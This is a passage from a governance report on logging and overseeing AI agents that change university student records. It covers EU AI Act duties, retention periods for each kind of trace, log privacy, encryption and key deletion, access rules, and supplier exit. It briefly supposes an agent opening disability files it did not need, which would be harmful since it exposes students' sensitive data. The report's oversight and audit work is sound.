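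- Article 14 requires a design that people can effectively oversee. They must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.
- Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months.
- Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

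Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems. A log for a high-risk agent in education could therefore meet the article's wording by showing when the agent ran and which tools it called, but not which students' files it opened. The university would still need the fuller entries described earlier to answer a request like J.M.'s.

An agent that stops halfway through an admission, after withdrawing the place from one applicant but before offering it to the next, has arguably not stopped in the "safe state" that Article 14 refers to. The Act doesn't spell out what a safe state is for a database, but a reasonable reading is that staff can identify every unfinished case and no queued change runs later.

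A manager's name on an organisation chart is weak evidence of compliance with the oversight requirement. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a commentary from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says a deployer should be able to produce the name of a reviewer with the authority to decide, the event that triggers intervention, the route for escalating a problem, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. This goes further than the text of Article 26, but a drill in halting the system would produce most of this evidence.

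The text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets six months as the minimum and requires logs to be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. Six months would have covered the 134 days that PowerSchool's investigators needed, but it might be too short for an admission decision that an applicant challenges a year later. The duty covers only logs under the deployer's control. If the agent's logs exist only on the supplier's computers, the university may comply with Article 26 and still have no logs to show a student, so its contract should give it a copy.

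Under Article 25, a university can also unintentionally become a provider if it gives a general assistant a high-risk purpose, such as ranking applicants. It then has to meet the design and logging requirements itself. The 2026 amendments oblige the original supplier to help with documentation, known limitations and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. An admissions office that ignores such a clause would take on the provider's duties without the information it needs to fulfil them.

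## Which traces should a university keep, for how long, and who may read them?

A log that lets the registrar reconstruct every withdrawal also holds personal information about students and staff. The sample entry for student 20417 shows that the student left on 3 March and that clerk 31 approved the change at 10:12. A year of such entries would show whose disability files the agent opened and how quickly clerk 31 works. The US standards agency NIST warns in its catalogue of security controls, which STIGViewer reproduces, that audit records can reveal personal information, especially if they include inputs or show when people use a system.

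The law sets a few minimum periods but mostly leaves the choice to the university. CNIL, France's data protection regulator, gives detailed but non-binding advice in its *Délibération no 2021-122 du 14 octobre 2021* (2021). It recommends keeping logs for six months to a year in most cases. An organisation can usually justify up to three years if it can show that misuse of the data would put people at serious risk and that it has procedures for investigating misuse.

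### How late do disputes arise?

Some errors surface long after a six-month log has been deleted. If the agent drops a student from a compulsory course in March, nobody may notice until the graduation check 15 months later. People may ask about look-ups of their records even later. In *Pankki S*, J.M. asked about look-ups that were about four and a half years old, and the CJEU (the EU's Court of Justice) held that the right of access covered them even though they took place before the GDPR applied. But the log data still existed, and the judgment doesn't say how long an organisation must keep such data.

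A university can settle most late disputes without the whole log. In the graduation case, the registrar needs the student's request, the old and new values, and the approval. The university can keep these in the student's file for as long as the file exists. CNIL similarly says that an organisation can document disclosures by means other than a log.

Reads are different because the log may be the only evidence that an agent opened a disability file it didn't need. The student has no reason to ask about it soon, because nothing visible has happened. This is the best argument for keeping some log entries longer than a year.

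CNIL also argues that long retention deters staff from snooping, because they know the log will last. That may work for clerks, but a longer retention period won't stop an agent that reads too much because a tool returned the whole file. Organisations often justify long periods by the time limit for prosecuting staff who misuse data, but CNIL doesn't accept that as the only reason.

### What does a long log expose?

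A thief who copies the log gets everything in it. Cutting the retention period from three years to one mainly removes former students and older events, because most current students will appear in the log within a term or two. Keeping medical letters out of the log protects everyone in it, so what the log contains probably matters more than how long the university keeps it.

Outsiders may obtain logs through legal requests as well as theft. A court order, subpoena or freedom of information request may compel the University of Michigan to release log data, according to its logging standard (2018, last updated in June 2025). Keeping logs for a short time limits how much data a university would have to release.

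The log also lets managers watch their staff. A record that a clerk approved 30 withdrawals in four minutes helps detect approvals nobody has read, but it also records the clerk's performance. CNIL warns that using logs for anything other than security may be a misuse of the data. Switzerland's data protection commissioner, EDÖB, states that logging must not serve to monitor the behaviour of people who process personal data. The earlier suggestion of planting wrong proposals and counting how many the clerks catch therefore needs care. The office should tell clerks about the test beforehand and report one figure for the whole team.

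A log can keep data that the university has deleted elsewhere. If the university deletes a medical letter after a year but keeps the agent's prompts containing it for three, a copy survives for another two years. CNIL accepts that keeping log data somewhat longer than the original is often unavoidable, but recommends making the extra time as short as possible and not copying record data into logs. The GDPR's right to erasure has exceptions, for instance for data needed in legal claims, so the university may not have to delete everything a student asks it to, but it still needs a reason for each item it keeps.

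### A retention period for each trace

A single retention period for the whole log would be too short for some traces and too long for others. Existing rules give little help with the traces that agents add. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, looked at the American rules for broker-dealers and the EU's AI Act, neither of which settles whether a firm must keep an agent's prompts, the material it retrieved or its reasoning.

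The periods below are a proposal for a university whose agents read and change student records. They are not legal requirements, and local law may require longer or shorter ones.

| Trace | Use | Sensitivity | Proposed period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata on reads and refusals | Finding over-reading and attacks | Moderate, or high for disability, medical and disciplinary files | 1 year, or 3 years for those sensitive files |
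| Metadata on changes and messages | Finding every case with the same fault | Moderate | 3 years |
| Values before and after | Undoing a change, settling a dispute | The same as the field itself | As long as the student's record, and stored with it |
| Approvals | Showing who agreed to what | Moderate, mainly for staff | 3 years, then replace the clerk's name with "a clerk" |
| Full prompts and retrieved documents | Explaining why the agent went wrong | High | 90 days |
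| Screenshots | Checking what a screen agent saw and clicked | Very high, since they can show other students | 30 days |
| Versions of the model, instructions and access rules | Linking errors to a faulty version | Low, with no personal data | As long as any entry refers to them |

The three-year period for changes gives the university time to trace a fault that affects many students. If the registrar finds at the graduation check that one version of the agent confused two courses, the metadata will still identify the other students it dropped. The longer period for reads of sensitive files follows CNIL's reasoning about high-risk data. But an entry showing that someone opened a student's disability file suggests that the student has a disability, so the university should restrict access to those entries more tightly than to the rest.

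Keeping prompts for ninety days will sometimes not be long enough. Suppose a summary leaves out a student's condition, as in the earlier adviser example, and the student complains five months later. The university will have deleted the prompt that would explain the mistake. But the student's original message is still in the file, so a clerk can see that the withdrawal was wrong and correct it.

Agents with a lasting memory don't fit this scheme well. Shah and Kathrotia point out that if an agent saves something from a conversation to memory, the relevant part of the conversation must be kept for as long as the memory is. Otherwise, nobody can trace where the memory came from.

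### How do published schedules compare?

A minimum retention period for logs protects evidence, and a maximum protects privacy. Michigan State University's *System Log Files, Access Logs* (2015) and Portland State University's *OIT Security Event Logging Standard* set only a minimum. The log policy of Université Toulouse Capitole (2023) and KCTCS's *Log Retention & Storage Requirements Best Practices*, written for Kentucky's community colleges, set a maximum. The University of Iowa's *BOR log guides*, which cover all of the state's public universities, set both.

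The retention period can also depend on the data in the system, as in the University of Oklahoma's *8.2.2.7 System Logging Standard* and a guideline from the University at Buffalo. For comparison, the table includes the rule for US federal agencies from *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB).

| Source | Logs covered | Period |
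|---|---|---|
| Michigan State University | System and access logs | At least 30 days |
| KCTCS | Authentication and access logs | At most 90 days |
| University of Michigan | Security logs | At least 90 or 180 days, depending on the data |
| University of Iowa | Access, application and database logs | 90 days to 1 year |
| Université Toulouse Capitole | Computer logs | At most 1 year |
| Portland State University | Event logs | At least 1 year |
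| University of Oklahoma | Logs of systems with student information | 30 days in active storage, 3 years in an archive |
| University at Buffalo | Security logs | At least 92 days, or 6 years under some federal laws |
| OMB | Federal agencies' logs | At least 1 year, searchable for 6 months |

There is no consensus on how long to keep logs. Within 90 days, a Kentucky college would delete a record of who opened an application, but the record could last three years in Oklahoma if the application held student data. The proposed three years for records of changes matches Oklahoma's period. Keeping these records that long in Iowa would need a formal exception, which the guidelines allow when there is a business need.

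Federal practice has moved towards keeping logs for shorter periods. The previous rule required agencies to keep them for 30 months in total, according to *From M-21-31 to M-26-14*, a commentary by the software vendor Elastic. OMB withdrew it in May 2026 because keeping vast amounts of log data "without clear utility" had been neither workable nor cost-effective for most agencies.

The guidance in NIST's catalogue, as reproduced by Open Security Architecture, is that organisations should keep audit records until they no longer need them for administrative, legal, audit or other operational purposes. The catalogue doesn't specify a number of days. The U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Audit and Accountability (AU) Standard* (2025), which applies the catalogue to the Department's own systems, requires each record to establish what happened, when, where, from what source,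 with what outcome and who was involved. One of its privacy controls limits personal information in the log to items that a privacy risk assessment has identified.

None of this was written for AI agents. NIST plans versions of its controls for single agents and for groups of agents, but its project page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, updated in October 2026, still lists both as proposed use cases.

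### Storage is cheap for metadata

Suppose all the university's agents together produce 200,000 log events a day. Shah and Kathrotia's records averaged 524 bytes, so a day's metadata takes up about 105 megabytes:

200,000 × 524 bytes = 104.8 MB a day, or about 38 GB a year

Text and images need far more space. The next table assumes 50 kilobytes per event for text and 500 kilobytes for screenshots. The screenshot figure is within Shah and Kathrotia's estimate of hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes per thousand events.

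| Trace | Per day | Per year | Stored at any time under the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 105 MB | 38 GB | At most 115 GB (3 years) |
| Full text | 10 GB | 3.7 TB | 900 GB (90 days) |
| Screenshots of every event | 100 GB | 36.5 TB | 3 TB (30 days) |

An ordinary laptop could hold three years of metadata, so the reason to limit how long it is kept is privacy rather than cost. Both are reasons to keep screenshots for only a short time. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing only the relevant part of the screen, storing only what changed between images, or blacking out personal data before archiving.

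### Making a stolen log less useful

Software can replace each student number in the log with a keyed hash, a code computed from the number and a secret key. Student 20417 might appear as "a81f" in every entry, so an investigator can see which entries concern the same person. Someone with the key can find that student's entries by computing the code again. If the code were computed without a key, a thief could guess the numbers, as with the status values described earlier.

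Keyed hashes don't make the log anonymous. The university can still link each code to a student, and anyone who knows that a particular student withdrew at 10:14 on 3 March might work out which code is theirs. Screenshots can't be protected this way, because nobody can view an image that has been replaced with a code.

A similar method works for the details of a call. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling and recording agents' actions, can store a code in the log instead of a sensitive value. In a dispute, the university produces the value and an auditor checks that it matches the code. This works only if the university has kept the value elsewhere, such as in the student's file.

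A university should keep prompts and retrieved documents in a separate encrypted store, with only a reference in the main log. An auditor can then count unapproved withdrawals without seeing any medical letters. Separate storage also makes deletion easier. Removing an entry from a hash-chained log would break the chain, so *aiAuthZ* clears only the encrypted contents and leaves the entry in place. The log still passes its integrity check because the chain covers fingerprints of the contents, not the encrypted text. *aiAuthZ* also logs each clearing.

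The university can also keep the encrypted text but delete the key, which makes the text unreadable. *Agent Flight Recorder* computes the key for each event from a master key that covers a longer period. Anyone who has the master key can compute an event's key again, so deleting the event's key achieves nothing while the master key exists. But destroying the master key makes everything from that period unreadable, including cases the university still needs.

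A registrar could avoid this by creating an independent random key for each case. The withdrawal agent would need about 1,500 keys a year, which is easy to manage. Deleting the key for case W-0612 would make only that case's stored text unreadable. The registrar would have to delete every copy of the key, including those in backups. Université Toulouse Capitole's backup policy identifies logs that contain personal data so that they aren't kept for more than a year. It is uncertain whether deleting a key counts as erasure under the GDPR. *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that this depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining metadata can be linked to a person.

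### Stopping deletion during a dispute

When a student complains, the office has to suspend deletion for that case, which is known as a hold. If each case has its own key, the office takes that key off the deletion schedule. Tarleton State University's *AU-11* requires staff to keep logs connected with a known incident until it is closed. Iowa's guidelines allow incident records to be kept indefinitely.

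The hold must start when the complaint arrives, because the prompts may be due for deletion within days. If the complaint suggests that other students had the same problem, the hold should cover every case handled by that version of the agent. Each hold also needs a review date. Otherwise, records kept under forgotten holds will build up into the permanent log that the schedule was meant to prevent.

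### Who may read the log?

Université Toulouse Capitole has unusually strict rules for its logs. Line managers have no access to logs that contain personal data. For the first three months, system administrators may consult the logs for specific tasks. The logs then move to a second store, which only the head of information security and people he or she names may open, and only to answer an official demand or a request from the person concerned. If a suspected incident turns out to be a false alarm, staff destroy the results of the analysis at once.

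Three months is too short for a registrar, who may need to trace a wrong withdrawal after six months. The two stores are still worth copying, with a change that would let the registrar ask the security office to search for a named case after the first period, but not browse the traces.

| Reader | Reasonable access |
|---|---|
| Clerk | Entries for the cases they are handling |
| Registrar | Metadata for the office's agents, and the text of disputed cases |
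| Line manager | Team totals, but no records of individual staff |
| Security staff | Whatever an open investigation requires |
| Internal auditor | Metadata, and a random sample of full cases |
| Student or member of staff | An extract about themselves, on request |

The system should log every search of the log, along with the case that justified the search. CNIL also suggests an alert whenever an authorised account changes log data. Deleting logs outside the schedule should require two people. The U.S. Department of Education lists this control for moving or deleting logs by hand. OMB's highest maturity level requires two approvals to retire logs and gives staff access only when they need it.

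Requests from outside the university need a separate procedure. At the University of Michigan, a department that receives a subpoena for its logs must consult the security office or the university's lawyers before responding. A clerk in the registrar's office may not realise that such a rule covers an agent's log, so the registrar's instructions should say so.

### What should a student receive after a wrong change?

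Agent logs mostly serve the people who build and run the agents. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found that several agent systems produce detailed records for developers but nothing equivalent for the person whose account or work changed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to let users inspect what an agent did on their behalf. Such access wouldn't help student 20417, because the withdrawal agent acts on behalf of the registrar.

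The university therefore has to write its own account for the student. It should cover:

- what changed, when, and what the record showed before
- that an AI agent made the change, and whether a clerk approved it
- which message or form the agent relied on
- which of the student's files the agent opened, and for what purpose
- which offices and outside bodies received the wrong status, and which have since corrected it
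- how to dispute the account or ask for further repairs

A raw log would be a poor substitute for the account, because it might contain other people's data and few students could interpret it. But the student should be able to ask for the underlying entries, with other people's details removed, to check the account. In Denmark, according to CLEMENS, an organisation must make a written assessment before withholding an employee's name.

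European students can already claim much of this under the GDPR. American students have a weaker right under FERPA. George Washington University's *Documenting FERPA Disclosures* (2026) confirms that a student may inspect the disclosure record that the law requires, but that record leaves out what the university's own officials read and doesn't have to include recipients' contact details. An American university would have to offer the fuller account voluntarily.

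The account doesn't need to reveal how the agent works. Stanford University advises against publishing the suppliers and model versions of high-risk systems, because these details could help attackers. A student can understand a mistaken withdrawal without knowing the model version. A European university may still have to name the supplier if the student asks who received their data.

### When a supplier holds the log

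If the supplier runs the agent, it may also hold the only full record of what the agent did. *Beyond Compliance*, a proposed framework for governing student data, argues that a university can't outsource responsibility for using such data ethically (Varadaraju and Vijayakumar, 2026). CNIL recommends that contracts require suppliers to keep logs to the same standard as the organisation itself. Stanford also says the records should distinguish what the supplier's platform did from what the agent did for the university.

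The university should receive copies of the log throughout the contract, ideally every day. A supplier that goes bankrupt or ends in a dispute may hand over nothing. At the end of the contract, the supplier should provide:

- the remaining log entries, in a format that other software can read
- the keys to any encrypted text the university still needs
- the dates on which the model, instructions and access rules changed
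- a list of other companies that received student data

The university should check the log before the supplier deletes anything. It can look for missing entry numbers and compare the logged changes with its own database. It should take particular care with cases under a hold, because their prompts may exist only on the supplier's computers.

After that, the supplier should delete its copies of the logs, prompts, documents, screenshots and backups, and anything the agent saved to memory. Deletion from memory is the hardest to verify. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) tested commercial agents that remember their users and found that complete deletion greatly reduced the personal information researchers could recover, but didn't always remove it. The agents' displays of what they remembered were incomplete, so an empty memory screen is weak evidence that the information is gone.

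The university can also test the deletion with the marker method described earlier. During the contract, it gives the agent records of a few synthetic students. After the deletion, but before the university's account closes, it asks the agent about them. If the agent returns any of their details, the deletion has failed. Even if it returns none, the data may still exist somewhere the agent can't reach, so the contract should also require a signed statement of what the supplier deleted and when its last backups expire.
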